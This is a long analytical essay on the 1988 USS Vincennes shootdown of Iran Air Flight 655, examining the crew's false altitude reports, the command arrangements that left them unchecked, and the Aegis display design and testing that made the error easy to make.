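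The theory does not predict who will make such an error, or when. The crew's recorded warnings to an "Iranian fighter" still gave the aircraft's altitude correctly, and the false reports began only about three minutes after the F-14 identification. Believing that the aircraft was a fighter was therefore not enough to distort the crew's readings. Something else must have changed in the last seconds, such as the level of stress or how easily range and altitude could be confused.

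Klein's own explanation relied more on the display. The character read-out showed the current altitude but no trend, so a sailor had to remember earlier figures to know whether an aircraft was climbing, which was too hard under pressure. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist best known for research on biases, wrote on the website Edge that Klein "dislikes the very word 'bias'" and was himself biased in favor of intuition. The two explanations can be combined, because someone who cannot easily see a trend can more easily imagine the one he expects.

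### Five sailors and one shout

Rogers rejected the diagnosis, citing the medical team's own words. In a memoir passage that Roberts reproduces, he recounts asking the team how five people at five consoles could all have seen something that the tapes contradicted. The team agreed that expectation can lead people to misread data, but considered it "highly implausible" that five or more sailors, most with long experience of the equipment, would all make the same misreading. Its draft report found the crew psychologically ready for combat and recommended no changes.

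This depends on the same question of independence, although it sounds like a retraction. Suppose each of five sailors has a one in ten chance of misreading the altitude, another invented figure. If they work separately, the chance that all five misread it is 1 in 100,000. If any one of them can persuade the other four by announcing a descent, the chance that all five come to believe the aircraft is descending is about 41%.

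The team assumed that all five had studied their displays for some time. But at least one sailor who remembered a descent had a console that didn't show altitude, and others may have remembered the falling wreckage. It is therefore implausible that five distortions occurred simultaneously, but much less implausible that one distortion spread.

Rogers also had an obvious interest in the answer, because a fault in the system was a likelier cause if his crew had not imagined the descent. Dotterway (1992) took a similar view in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis that Roberts supervised. Dotterway compared the sailors' recollections with the tapes statistically and concluded that stress mattered less than the original diagnosis implied. The thesis put more weight on the confusion of two aircraft. Dotterway also interviewed Rogers, so the thesis is not fully independent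 of Rogers's account.

### What a diagnosis of the mind leaves out

The experts who diagnosed scenario fulfillment after the shootdown knew, as the crew did not, that the aircraft was an airliner and that it was climbing, so they were looking for the cause of a known mistake. They could find expectation and stress on almost any warship in a gunfight, including those whose crews read their displays correctly. To show that expectation and stress caused the error, they would have needed to know how often crews in the same state get the altitude right.

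The diagnosis also affected who took the blame. Before the report came out, unnamed Pentagon officials quoted in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* attributed the disaster to overwrought sailors who had misread accurate radar data. Crist treated the problem as one of crew temperament when he recommended that the Navy consider a program to manage stress and wrote that such sophisticated ships needed people of the highest "personal suitability".

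The investigators considered the ship's equipment as well as the sailors' psychology. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. When Carlucci released the report, he announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times. But the phrase "scenario fulfillment" makes it easy to end the explanation with the coordinator's error. Dotterway instead asked what could have corrected him. Roberts reports that Dotterway mapped the incident as a set of feedback loops and found many in which one error encouraged another, but only one that counteracted an error.

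### Telling distortion from a slip

Either scenario fulfillment or a simple swap of range and altitude would have led the coordinator to report falsely that the aircraft was descending, so the direction of the error does not show which one caused it.

Other errors are more useful evidence, because a mix-up between two numbers cannot explain them. GW told Rogers the aircraft had veered into an attack profile, and later said it had seemed to turn towards the Montgomery. The recorded course stayed at 210 or 211 degrees from 20 miles until just before the launch. Rogers thought the aircraft was on a constant bearing, the sign of a collision course, but its recorded bearing moved from 025 degrees at 34 miles to 010 at 10 miles. These mistakes all made the aircraft seem more dangerous, which supports some role for expectation. They are weaker evidence about the coordinator, since other men made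 them. The Vincennes was also turning hard, which may have made the aircraft's movement difficult to judge.

The frigate Sides provides a rough comparison because its crew heard the aircraft labeled an F-14 but still saw that it was climbing. Two of them thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. Cox writes that their captain, David Carlson, also thought it was an airliner, because it was climbing gradually and showed no sign of a fighter's electronics. The Fogarty report gives slightly different reasons, saying Carlson thought that the aircraft would pass clear of his ship and that an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. This suggests that he considered it harmless even if it was a fighter. Because his crew were not in the gunfight, the comparison cannot separate the effect of expectation from that of stress.

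An experiment could separate scenario fulfillment from simple misreading. Researchers would show many trained operators the same climbing aircraft on the same display, and tell only some of them to expect an attack. They would also vary the noise and time pressure, which the Navy later studied in experiments on stress. If false reports of descent became more common under pressure whatever the operators expected, simple misreading would be the better explanation. If they became more common mainly among operators who expected an attack, the medical experts would have been right about the mechanism. The researchers would also need to repeat the test with a diving aircraft and operators who expected an airliner, to see whether expectation could hide a real attack.

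## Why the captain relied on his crew's reports

The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer with no authority to fire, either misread a number or imagined that the aircraft was diving. His false report mattered because Captain Rogers believed it and nobody who heard it before the launch corrected it.

### From the console to the captain

The coordinator spoke to the officers over internal circuit 15, which the ship's battle plan reserved for the captain and the few people who coordinated parts of the fight. On 3 July the identification supervisor, a radar controller and several others had also connected to it, according to the US Department of Defense report. The crew knew the standard procedure for calling a particular person before speaking but did not always follow it. Fogarty linked the circuit's poor quality that morning to the number of people using it, and asked the Navy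 to find the exact cause.

On an open circuit, one sailor can warn everybody at once, as the identification supervisor did when he reported the aircraft to "all stations" as an F-14. But no particular listener has to answer or check the report. The coordinator testified that he repeated his reports at every break in the talk because he was afraid the officers, busy with the gunboats, were forgetting about the aircraft. If one of them had replied with the altitude from his own display, the coordinator would at least have had a reason to look again.

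GW, the force air-warfare officer, sat to Rogers's left and passed the reports on to him. Rogers could also listen to circuit 15, so he may have heard about the descent from both the coordinator and GW, although GW was relying on the coordinator. Crist wrote that GW told his captain of the descent "as a fact". Rogers testified that his confidence in one officer "confirmed to me that the aircraft was, in fact, a threat". The censors removed the officer's name, but Rogers almost certainly meant GW.

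Rogers's own console stayed focused on the gunboats. He did not usually read its character read-out because, he said, his operators were better trained to do so. According to Fogarty, the large screen in front of the captain covered 64 miles by the time the aircraft appeared, so it probably showed the aircraft's symbol closing on the ship, but not its altitude.

Rogers also had very little time. He decided to fire 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat, according to Fogarty. Crist declined to fault Rogers for watching the boats, which Rogers considered the more immediate danger.

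One check on the aircraft's identity had already failed. On 28 June the task force had sent its ships a list of airline flights, which showed Flight 655 leaving Bandar Abbas at 0620Z on Sundays and Tuesdays, and 3 July was a Sunday. The identification supervisor looked at the schedule when the aircraft first appeared but did not find a match. Cox says the ship's air-warfare coordinator ordered the check, and blames its failure on the darkness of the room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

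### Command by negation

Crist thought that using "command by negation" made Rogers depend even more on GW. Under this system, a commander tells his subordinates in advance what he wants and lets them act on their own judgment. They announce what they are about to do and go ahead unless he says no. Navies use it because a commander facing many fast aircraft and missiles cannot approve every step in time.

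The system depends on the commander noticing mistakes he should veto, which requires information from a source other than the subordinate making them. Rogers had almost no independent information about the aircraft.

Rogers's standing orders allowed only him and the tactical action officer, who was directing the fight against the boats, to release weapons, and they specifically excluded GW. GW could recommend an attack, but Rogers had to turn the firing key. Rogers refused GW once, when GW asked to engage at 20 miles and Rogers knew the ship had no electronic evidence of a fighter. But when GW later told him that the aircraft was descending rapidly, nothing Rogers was looking at contradicted the report.

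### The changed watch

The ship's battle plan dated from 1985, under the previous captain, and the Navy had used it as a model for other Aegis cruisers in the Pacific. Rogers changed it on the way to the Gulf, where the Vincennes would coordinate air defense for the task force. After meeting with his senior officers, he decided that the combat systems officer and the operations officer would share the post of GW. The tactical action officer would run the surface battle, while GW handled the air picture and the reports to Rear Admiral Less's staff.

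Rogers gave the new post to his best air-warfare officer, who had served on the ship for five years and was fully qualified to run its own air defense. The job of ship's air-warfare coordinator went to an officer whom Crist described as inexperienced and trained only on the job. In about the last 30 seconds before Rogers turned the key, this officer pressed "engage" four times while the system kept prompting him to select a weapon.

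Fogarty found that the new arrangement also took coordination of the ship's air defense away from the ship's air-warfare coordinator, leaving him "largely as a console operator". GW took over that work on top of the force's air defense and the radio link to Less, which in Fogarty's view made it harder for GW to assess the aircraft independently. Before the change, a qualified coordinator would have stood between the air-defense consoles and the captain's advisers. Crist concluded that Rogers had lost a double check on the reports from those consoles.

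Crist nevertheless called the change a sound tactical decision, because nothing in the ship's drills had suggested it would fail. But the drills were a limited test. In the largest, off the Philippines on 9 May, the crew had to distinguish 17 attacking aircraft from other traffic, including ordinary flights near an American air base. They did so mainly by Mode IV, a coded reply that only friendly military aircraft can give. Neither an Iranian fighter nor an Iranian airliner would have sent that reply, so the exercise did little to prepare the crew to tell them apart.

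Rogers's seating plan included one possible check. He had placed the combat information center officer at a worktable behind GW to keep a record of events. This officer had no console, but he could see the large screens and GW's character read-out. He was probably the man who noticed the aircraft climbing slowly at about 0651Z and called out that it might be commercial, because the report appears to cite neighboring pages of testimony for the seating plan and the shout. If so, he may have read the altitude from the same display that GW later failed to consult.

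Fogarty judged the ship's battle doctrine sound, but he recommended strengthening the post of ship's air-warfare coordinator and relieving GW of radio duty whenever a ship divided its watch this way. Crowe supported both changes. These recommendations suggest that both admirals saw more wrong with the arrangement than they admitted in their general verdicts.

### GW's unread console

GW told investigators he had come to realize that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these sailors before and saw no reason to doubt them.

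Crist wrote that a quick look at the character read-out directly in front of GW would have shown the altitude increasing. He thought the shouting itself should have prompted a check, yet a highly qualified officer had relied on one or two petty officers and on his own expectation of an attack.

Crist could not prove that GW had the aircraft selected at that moment, because nobody could recover data from GW's console. But GW had followed its altitude earlier and apparently testified that he never saw a figure above 11,000 feet. The airliner passed that height at a range of about 16 miles. If he remembered correctly, he had stopped looking at the altitude more than half a minute before Rogers turned the key.

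Lack of time is only a partial excuse, because reading one number takes a second or two, and at 385 knots the aircraft took about nine seconds to cover a mile. GW, the officer coordinating air defense, was also talking to Rear Admiral Less's staff and advising Captain Rogers, so he was probably limited more by attention than by time.

The captain's trust in his crew was reasonable up to a point. The altitudes they gave in the radio warnings were correct until the aircraft was 20 miles away, and they sounded no different when they began to make mistakes. But the reported descent was a change from everything the ship had recorded until then, and it came just as he was deciding whether to fire, so it deserved a second look even if he trusted the crew.

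### Whether the altitude report decided the matter

Crowe defended Rogers's reliance on his crew. He wrote that watch teams train and work as a unit, and that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle. On the aircraft's altitude, he thought it "unlikely that this one piece of information would have settled the issue". An aircraft 9 miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship, whether it was climbing or descending. It had come from an airfield that fighters used, it was flying towards the ship during a gunfight, and it had not answered any warnings. Rogers testified that the altitude was one piece of information among many.

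Crist thought GW's last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Of everything Rogers had been told by then, Crist considered the reports of falling altitude, rising speed and closing range the most important.

The plan to fire at 20 miles supports Crowe's view. GW announced it when the aircraft was 28 miles away and the altitudes reaching Rogers were still correct, so the ship came close to firing without a widespread belief that the aircraft was diving. What happened next supports Crist's view. Rogers held his fire because he lacked electronic evidence, which never arrived. As the aircraft came from 20 miles to 12, it stayed silent, and Rogers received reports that it had turned towards his ships and was descending.

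Rogers would probably have fired even if nobody had mentioned altitude in the last half-minute. He believed that his ship's missile defenses became less effective inside 10 miles, and Iran had Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles. But a correct report that the aircraft had passed 12,000 feet and was still climbing would have given him a reason to doubt that he was under attack, and he had already shown that he would wait when the evidence was incomplete. When the aircraft was 12 miles away, he had about 19 seconds before it reached 10 miles. That was enough time for somebody to confirm the altitude, but perhaps not for Rogers to change his mind.

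Fogarty thought that Rogers might have held his fire if he had used only the computer's data. This does not settle the disagreement, because that data would have shown Rogers neither the military code nor the descent, so the effect of the altitude cannot be separated from that of the code. Crowe doubted that even the code mattered much, because without it the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy".

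Crowe and Crist agreed more about what the crew should have done. Crowe recommended that GW or the ship's air-warfare coordinator confirm important reports, such as a report of a descent, particularly when they change the situation just before the captain fires. Crist criticized GW for omitting this check.

### The silence of the Sides

The Elmer Montgomery never picked up the airliner on radar, so the Sides was the only other American warship close by with its own view of the flight. Cox writes that Carlson, the captain of the Sides, had his crew point a missile radar at the aircraft. A fighter's warning receiver would have detected the beam, and the pilot would probably have reacted, but this aircraft did not react. Fogarty's team noted that airliners do not normally carry such receivers.

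Carlson decided that the aircraft was no threat but did not tell the Vincennes. According to Cox, Carlson assumed that Aegis gave Rogers a better picture than he had. Aegis did have the better radar, but it could not identify the type of aircraft. The men making the decision were not consulting it, and Rogers was going by what his crew told him.

Rank may have made it harder for Carlson to speak up. About three minutes before the launch, the commander of the destroyer squadron had put the Sides under Rogers's tactical control, so Carlson would have been contradicting the officer in charge. The uncensored version of the US Department of Defense report shows that the Sides had sent a data-link message at 0648Z saying that its weapons were on the target. Anyone on the Vincennes who saw that message and heard nothing more could easily have assumed that the Sides agreed about the threat.

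The crew of the Sides also failed to get an important judgment to the people who needed it, even though they were outside the gunfight and had read the aircraft's altitude correctly. The two sailors who took the aircraft for a pilgrim flight said they had told their tactical action officer, who did not remember it. Another man described growing excitement and yelling in the room about a commercial aircraft.

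A call from Carlson would have been better evidence than another report from Rogers's own crew, because it would have come from a separate radar and crew. But Rogers might not have listened. He had already acknowledged one warning that the aircraft might be commercial and carried on.

### Less's approval

Rear Admiral Less was aboard his command ship, the USS Coronado, at a pier in Bahrain. Its equipment for receiving the data link on which ships shared their tracks was not working. Less had a voice radio and a separate display terminal, but Fogarty concluded that Less could not have verified the reports from the Vincennes. His operations office had the airline schedules, but nobody had plotted them in the room where he followed the battle.

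Less still agreed to GW's plan to fire at 20 miles, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. He gave three reasons: the Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14, it was heading for the ship, and he had ordered a warning. The information for the first two came from the Vincennes. Fogarty added that Less was confident in Rogers and in what Aegis could do.

Less's approval therefore brought no new evidence about the aircraft, though it could easily have reassured the crew. Rogers did not strictly need it, because the rules of engagement let a commander on the scene declare a force hostile when he had no time to consult his superiors. Fogarty considered Less's decision correct on the information he had. That is fair to Less, but the only senior officer outside the fight was relying on GW's account of the aircraft.

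### Control and correction

Fogarty mainly examined whether each officer had acted reasonably on what he knew. Rochlin (1990) argues in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* that this was the wrong emphasis. Naval tradition holds a captain responsible for everything on his ship, so naval inquiries tend to focus on whether he is to blame. Rochlin, a Berkeley researcher who had observed crews on aircraft carriers, wanted to know how Rogers had come to receive such inaccurate information.

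Rochlin's explanation starts from a distinction between control and management. A person who controls a process compares events with a model of everything that can happen and corrects any deviation. A person who manages accepts that the model is incomplete and revises it along the way, like an outfielder drifting back under a fly ball. Rochlin thought that working with Aegis had trained the Vincennes crew for control, in situations where the only uncertainty would come from an enemy trying to confuse the sensors. The crew of the Sides, with simpler equipment, were free to try different explanations until one fitted.

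Rochlin had seen a tactical action officer on the carriers combine reports from specialists into a single picture of the battle. He thought that on the Vincennes the missile system had become central instead, the tactical action officer was just another source of information, and the captain was left to approve or refuse a launch as "an authority rather than an expert".

The description of Rogers is apt, because he had the authority to fire but depended on others for nearly everything he knew about the aircraft. But Rochlin is wrong to write that Rogers depended on a new and inexperienced air-warfare officer, which treats GW and the ship's air-warfare coordinator as one person. GW, the adviser Rogers trusted, was the most experienced air-warfare officer on board, which makes the failure harder to explain. Rogers had also divided the work among his officers himself, so the technology was not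 solely to blame for the lack of an overall picture.

Rochlin also overstates his comparison with the Sides. He says that the two ships faced "precisely the same circumstances", but only the Vincennes was fighting gunboats and had an aircraft coming towards it, and he concedes that the Sides was under less pressure. He is more persuasive when he replies to those who blame the pressure. He argues that confusion and stress are normal in battle, so a warship whose crew cannot interpret its sensors under those conditions has failed as a weapon, however well its radar works.

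He also compares the case with the 1987 attack on the Stark. The crew of the Stark overlooked a real threat, while the crew of the Vincennes accepted misleading information about a false one. A navy that punishes captains only for overlooking real threats will push them towards accepting false ones. Fogarty listed the Stark among the influences on Rogers's decision.

Dotterway also looked for faults in the organization and found that the main one was a lack of negative feedback. In engineering, negative feedback is a signal that counteracts an error, as when a thermostat turns off the heating when a room gets too warm. Besides mapping feedback loops, Dotterway traces the events in order, showing how each changed the conditions for the next, and examines how the ship's tasks, structure, people and technology affected one another.

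The tactical information coordinator's informal leadership fits this approach. As the officers accepted his reports, he gained influence and the ship's air-warfare coordinator lost it, which gave the information coordinator more reason to speak up. Nothing within this loop would have slowed it down, but a question from GW would have, as would a rule requiring a second person to read out the altitude before a launch.

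Dotterway concluded that this lack of correction was the main reason the crew failed to tell two aircraft apart. That conclusion relies on the track-number theory, which is hard to reconcile with the timing of the false altitude reports. The argument about feedback holds without that theory, because a second reading of the right track would have exposed the error whether the coordinator had confused two aircraft, swapped range for altitude or imagined the dive.

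### Whether Rogers sought the fight

None of these accounts addresses why the gunfight happened. Several critics argued that Rogers had caused it by acting too aggressively and entering Iranian waters. Carlson made this argument in 1989 in *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine. Newsweek repeated it in its 1992 article "Sea of Lies", as did David Evans, a retired Marine officer, in *Proceedings* the following year.

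Cox, writing as the Navy's director of history, supports much of it. He says the Vincennes had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser", partly because of how Rogers handled it, and that Rogers had repeatedly lobbied Less for a more active role than air defense. On the morning of 3 July, Rogers took the ship 50 miles from its assigned station, and the squadron commander countermanded the move. An Iranian boat then fired about ten rounds ahead of the ship's helicopter, probably as a warning in Cox's view. Rogers turned back at full speed and crossed into Iranian waters, against standing orders. Cox adds that Less did not know where the ship was when he gave it permission to open fire.

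The US Department of Defense report differs on some of these points. In its account, the squadron commander sent the Vincennes north at 0412Z to investigate the gunboats, and the ship entered Iranian waters during the engagement. The censored public copy left out the finding about Iranian waters. According to the report, the Vincennes also sounded general quarters and headed north at high speed at 0613Z, two minutes before the helicopter reported being fired on. The timing may be a small error in a log, but the report does not explain it.

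In his testimony, Rogers defended his decision to fire on the boats. They had already attacked his helicopter, and its crew had identified them. He said he had been ready to break off when they seemed to pose no further threat, and changed his mind only when they turned towards his ships. They kept coming after his first shot. The boats were faster and more agile than the Vincennes, and in a massed attack they could hit its decks with rockets and gunfire.

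Other witnesses support part of this account. The captain of the Montgomery also thought two boats were closing, and his lookouts reported small-arms fire. The rules of engagement allowed a ship to pursue attackers into Iranian waters as long as they remained an imminent threat, and Fogarty found that Rogers had applied them correctly. Rogers's defense is weakest on whether the boats were still a threat. They turned towards two American warships that were approaching at high speed, and their crews may have thought they were the ones under attack.

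If the critics are right, Rogers is partly responsible for how little attention he could give the aircraft. Crowe's argument that a captain in battle has to rely on his team is a much weaker excuse for a captain who did not need to be in that battle. The critics' charge does less to explain why Rogers fired on the airliner, since a captain simply looking for a target would hardly have waited when his own adviser asked to shoot at 20 miles. It also does not explain why GW, whose main job was to watch the air, failed to check the altitude.

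## What the displays and software contributed

Klein blamed the altitude error partly on the character read-out, which showed an aircraft's current altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending. The recorded figures for Flight 655 suggest how hard it was to notice a climb.

### Two readings and a subtraction

An operator had to select the aircraft's symbol at his console. The character read-out then listed eleven kinds of information about that track. According to the US Department of Defense report, they included its number, identity, course, speed, altitude, transponder codes, bearing and range. To work out the change in altitude, the operator had to find the altitude in this list, remember it, read it again some seconds later and subtract one figure from the other.

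Between 34 and 16 miles from the ship, the airliner climbed from 6,160 feet to 11,230 feet in about three minutes. That is roughly 1,700 feet a minute, or less than 300 feet in ten seconds. A sailor who read 11,230 feet and looked back ten seconds later would have seen about 11,500. He would have recognized a climb only if he remembered the first number, perhaps after talking on a circuit or checking another track.

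The coordinator reported that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile. At 383 knots it covered 6.4 miles a minute, so it would have been descending at about 6,400 feet a minute. A rate-of-change indicator would have shown it climbing at 1,700 feet a minute, and even a simple up or down arrow would have shown that it was not descending.

An arrow would also have guarded against the range swap, because nobody could mistake it for a distance.

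Aegis could raise automatic alerts. Those listed in the report were based on the range of approaching aircraft and ships, and none concerned a change in altitude. One covered aircraft approaching between 15 and 30 miles away, which seems to describe Flight 655, yet the tapes show no target set off an alert during the engagement. The report does not explain why, and its public version may leave out some of the conditions for an alert.

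### What the large screens showed

Each of the four large screens could cover anything from 8 to 2,048 miles. On 3 July two of them covered only 8 miles, but the screens in front of GW and Rogers covered 64, enough to show the airliner from take-off.

Most of the information on the display that senior officers shared made the aircraft look dangerous. It had come from Bandar Abbas, it was heading for the ship, and its speed was increasing. The display did not show its altitude, which was rising and suggested that it was not a threat. Fogarty called altitude "one of the most useful indicators" that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

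The screens had room for a typed label of up to 24 characters, and at 0650Z an operator labeled the track "F-14". From then on, the screen showed a position that the radar kept updating and an identity that the operator had typed once. Fogarty describes nothing on the screen that would have distinguished the two. The label probably looked current because the symbol beside it kept moving, but the Mode II code it was based on had appeared briefly and never returned. A label such as "F-14 MODE II 0650Z" would have fit and given an officer a reason to ask whether anyone had seen the code since.

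GW's screen also showed the civil air corridor as a single line, slightly west of its true center. It did not show the corridor's edges, so it did nothing to correct Rogers's belief that airliners kept to the centerline.

### The wrong buttons

The tapes also recorded the ship's air-warfare coordinator struggling with the firing sequence. He began it at 0652Z by pressing "assign". When his console displayed "select weapon", he pressed "engage", and the same message came back. He pressed "assign" again and then "engage" three more times, getting the same message each time. The correct button was labeled "Standard missile", the name of the weapon. He pressed it three seconds after Rogers turned the key.

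The missile system supervisor kept requesting a guidance radar before anyone had authorized one. He may have been trying to get it as soon as it became available, or he may not have known which step was missing.

Before the investigation was published, Time reported that agitated sailors had fumbled a complex firing sequence. The log supports this, but it does not show whether poor design or poor training was to blame, because the coordinator had not completed his qualification. A better-trained officer would presumably have known that "select weapon" meant pressing the button labeled with the weapon's name. But the console gave its operator little help, repeating the same message after five wrong presses.

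The wrong presses did not cause the shootdown, and they delayed the launch by at most about three seconds. They are more useful as evidence of the kind of mistake people were making in that room. Expecting an F-14 to attack would not make a man press "engage" when he needed "Standard missile". If one officer could make an ordinary slip five times in little more than a minute, it is easier to believe that a petty officer mixed up two numbers on a list. This is only modest support for the range swap, since the two men had different jobs and levels of experience.

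### What "functioned as designed" means

Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent and wrote that "it functioned as designed". Crowe agreed in the second endorsement of the US Department of Defense report that it had "performed as designed", but both admirals asked for changes to the design.

These positions are consistent because a system can fully meet its specification and still be hard to use in combat. The verdict means that the equipment did what its specification required. The radar measured the altitude correctly, and the consoles displayed it when an operator selected the track. The specification did not require the large screens to show altitude, or any display to show whether it was rising or falling.

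There is strong evidence that the equipment worked, although the Navy found a fault in the IFF antenna during a routine check after the shootdown. One of the 16 components that steer the antenna's beam had no power, and another was slightly weak. The analysts thought the effect was insignificant, though the fault could have allowed occasional stray detections.

Staff from the Navy's Aegis program office took part in the analysis. Their involvement does little to undermine the altitude data, which the airliner's transponder and witnesses on the USS Sides corroborated. But the program office had less reason to ask whether it had bought a good design, and the verdict does not settle that question.

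### The changes the admirals wanted

| Requested change | Who asked | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| An option to show altitude on the large screens | Fogarty | Senior officers could see altitude only on a console |
| An "ascending" or "descending" indicator on the large screens | Crowe | Operators had to remember and compare altitudes |
| A transponder query window that follows the selected track | Fogarty | The window stayed near Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew away from it |
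| More human-engineering work on the displays | Crowe | The captain could not easily pick out the most important information |

Crowe's indicator would probably have helped more than Fogarty's altitude option. With the altitude on the large screen, Rogers and GW could have read it without turning to their consoles, but they would still have had to remember the previous figure to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The indicator would have shown them directly that it was.

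The query window, the area from which the identification supervisor's equipment accepted transponder replies, may have been just as important. He had to move it by hand, and he left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought this was how another aircraft's military code was linked to the airliner. A window that followed the selected track would have made that mistake much less likely.

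Crowe made his request for human-engineering work after he and Carlucci visited an Aegis mock-up at Wallops Island and watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown. He wrote that, to their "inexperienced eyes", the captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. He wanted the vital data on the large screens so that officers would not have to keep looking back and forth between displays. Both men already knew what had gone wrong, which must have made the problem easier to see.

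It is unclear which of these changes the Navy made, or when. Fogarty asked it only to "reassess" the large screens and "investigate" a better query window, and Crowe wanted the indicator only "examined". On 19 August 1988 Carlucci sent the report to the secretary of the Navy for action, and he announced changes to the displays when he released it, but this does not show that ships received them. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes the Navy's plans to redesign a destroyer's steering controls after a 2017 collision, but does not say what happened to the Aegis displays.

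### Ding's case against the design process

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, traces the problem to the way the Navy bought Aegis. RCA, an electronics company, won the main contract in 1969 and developed the software by the "waterfall" method. Engineers using this method write the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the system, finishing each stage before starting the next. Users can try the system only near the end, when major changes are expensive.

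Ding argues that this makes accidents more likely. Displays tend to be confusing because nobody has watched operators use them, and developers may miss dangers that an experienced operator would recognize. When tests do reveal a problem, it may be too late to fix, so crews have to work around it.

Ding presents this as an alternative to two established theories. According to normal accidents theory, some accidents are inevitable in complex systems where one failure quickly leads to another. According to research on high reliability organizations, experienced, well-run teams can prevent such accidents. Ding objects that writers who apply these theories to military software usually start with equipment already in service, after many of the decisions that affect safety have been made.

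Ding's best evidence about the Vincennes comes from Matt Jaffe, who worked on Aegis at RCA in the mid-1970s. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of the same kind, and he wanted the display to include a rate-of-change indicator for altitude. In a 2023 interview with Ding, he recalled that he "wound up literally screaming" at his boss about it. He also said RCA would send the Navy a requirements document and get one meeting of a few hours in return.

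A 1989 article in *Aerospace America* noted that without the indicator, controllers had to work out the change "in their heads, on scratch pads, or on a calculator" in the middle of combat. Ding connects this to the possible range swap. He also argues that Aegis should have alerted operators when it changed an aircraft's track number. Such an alert would have been a sensible safeguard, even though the timing suggests that the reused number does not explain the coordinator's reports.

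Ding also cites Pew's testimony to Congress that designers decide what to automate while they are still defining a system's basic architecture. Pew wanted better ways to study, at that stage, how operators would perform. This concern about early design fits the altitude error better than his warning about trusting a computer too much.

By Ding's count, Fogarty's report mentions Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. The inquiry was about what happened on 3 July, so the omission does not show whether RCA did good work. But the investigation that found the system "functioned as designed" never examined how RCA and the Navy had arrived at that design.

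### The dispute over testing

Before the shootdown, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programs for Congress, had warned that the Pentagon lacked realistic targets and simulators of enemy equipment. As a result, GAO said, the Navy would put its Aegis cruiser into service without fully demonstrating what it could do in representative combat conditions.

In June 1987 four House members asked GAO to examine the Pentagon's testing of major weapons. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) covered six systems, including Aegis, and came out on 26 July, just over three weeks after the shootdown. It concluded that the tests were not good enough to show how well the weapons would work in combat, that their results tended to be too favorable, and that the Pentagon's testing office had given Congress incomplete or inaccurate accounts of them. Time summed up the report's judgment of that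 office as "a failure".

According to Ding, GAO found that RCA's test site in New Jersey was on land and could not fire missiles, and that the version of Aegis tested there differed from the one in service. On the test ranges, threats came only from a predictable area. Crews could also tell a test was about to begin when other aircraft left, so they could often guess the direction, timing and type of attack. In its September 1988 testimony, also called *Weapons Testing*, GAO added that the Pentagon often changed test plans after approving them, which made the tests less realistic and favored the weapons. The tests also put too little simulated combat stress on people and equipment.

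GAO had finished its fieldwork in March 1988, so the shootdown could not have influenced the evidence it collected. Press criticism that summer was more susceptible to hindsight. Time reported that some in Washington suspected officials of leaking the "human error" finding to protect Aegis, which defended the Navy's aircraft carriers. "The Navy has to protect the Aegis," a congressional aide told Time. Newsweek's 1992 investigation claimed that the Navy had not dared risk failure in the sea trials because Congress might have stopped funding the program. These claims suggest a motive for easy tests, but an anonymous aide's opinion does not prove that anyone leaked the finding to protect Aegis.

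The critics also told Time that Aegis suited the open ocean better than the crowded Gulf. Fogarty partly agreed, writing that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were designed mainly for the open ocean. Crowe admitted that operating close to an airfield could severely reduce the system's advantages, but he blamed geography. He thought an Aegis cruiser was still the best defense against Iran's Silkworm missiles, which could reach a ship within seconds of launch.

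Fogarty recommended that future missile exercises include some drones that imitate airliners, use the right transponder codes, and fly close to simulated enemies. Such an exercise might have exposed the weaknesses in the displays, especially if the crew had to fight boats at the same time.

GAO's findings are less direct evidence about the Vincennes than Ding's account suggests. GAO studied the version of Aegis for the DDG-51, a new class of destroyer, whereas the Vincennes was a cruiser. The two versions were related, so GAO's criticism is relevant, but it does not show that a test had revealed trouble with altitude readings or that the Navy had ignored such a result.

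### How much the design explains

Ding explains in a footnote that RCA's managers rejected Jaffe's indicator because the display had little space, extra information might overload the operators, and the radar's beam was too tall for a calculated rate of climb to be reliable. Jaffe's supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for the indicator. Jaffe accepted that some of these objections were valid.

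The radar objection to an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending is weak in this case, because Flight 655's recorded altitude rose steadily. It may have been stronger for other aircraft, since crews would soon have learned to ignore an arrow that kept switching between up and down. Overload was a better reason for caution. Crowe complained that the captain already had trouble picking out what mattered, so adding an arrow for every aircraft could have made the screens worse. Designers could have avoided this by showing the arrow only for a track that the crew was preparing to attack.

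A stronger reply to Ding is that the correct altitude was available and the crew had been using it in radio warnings. Other Aegis cruisers used the same kind of displays without shooting down an airliner, so the design alone cannot explain why the error happened on 3 July.

The display design can help explain why the error was easy to make and why nobody caught it. The read-out made the altitude trend hard to follow during a gunfight, and the large screens showed Rogers nothing he could use to question GW's report. A trend indicator on those screens could have corrected the mistake even though nobody in the crew decided to check.

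The evidence that the waterfall method caused the design flaw is weaker. Jaffe already had the combat experience that Ding says developers lacked, and he asked for the indicator while RCA was still designing the system. His managers refused, so late feedback was not the whole problem. Jaffe put more blame on the Navy, whose comments in the discussions came from senior officers who had never operated such systems. More meetings with the same officers might not have helped. Ding's source for the argument at RCA is also one engineer recalling, more than 40 years later, a feature that the shootdown had made seem essential.

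As an example of a better process, Ding describes flight-planning software that an Air Force unit called Kessel Run developed with frequent feedback from users. When the software had problems during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the unit fixed it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that the consequences of failure differed from those in his other cases.

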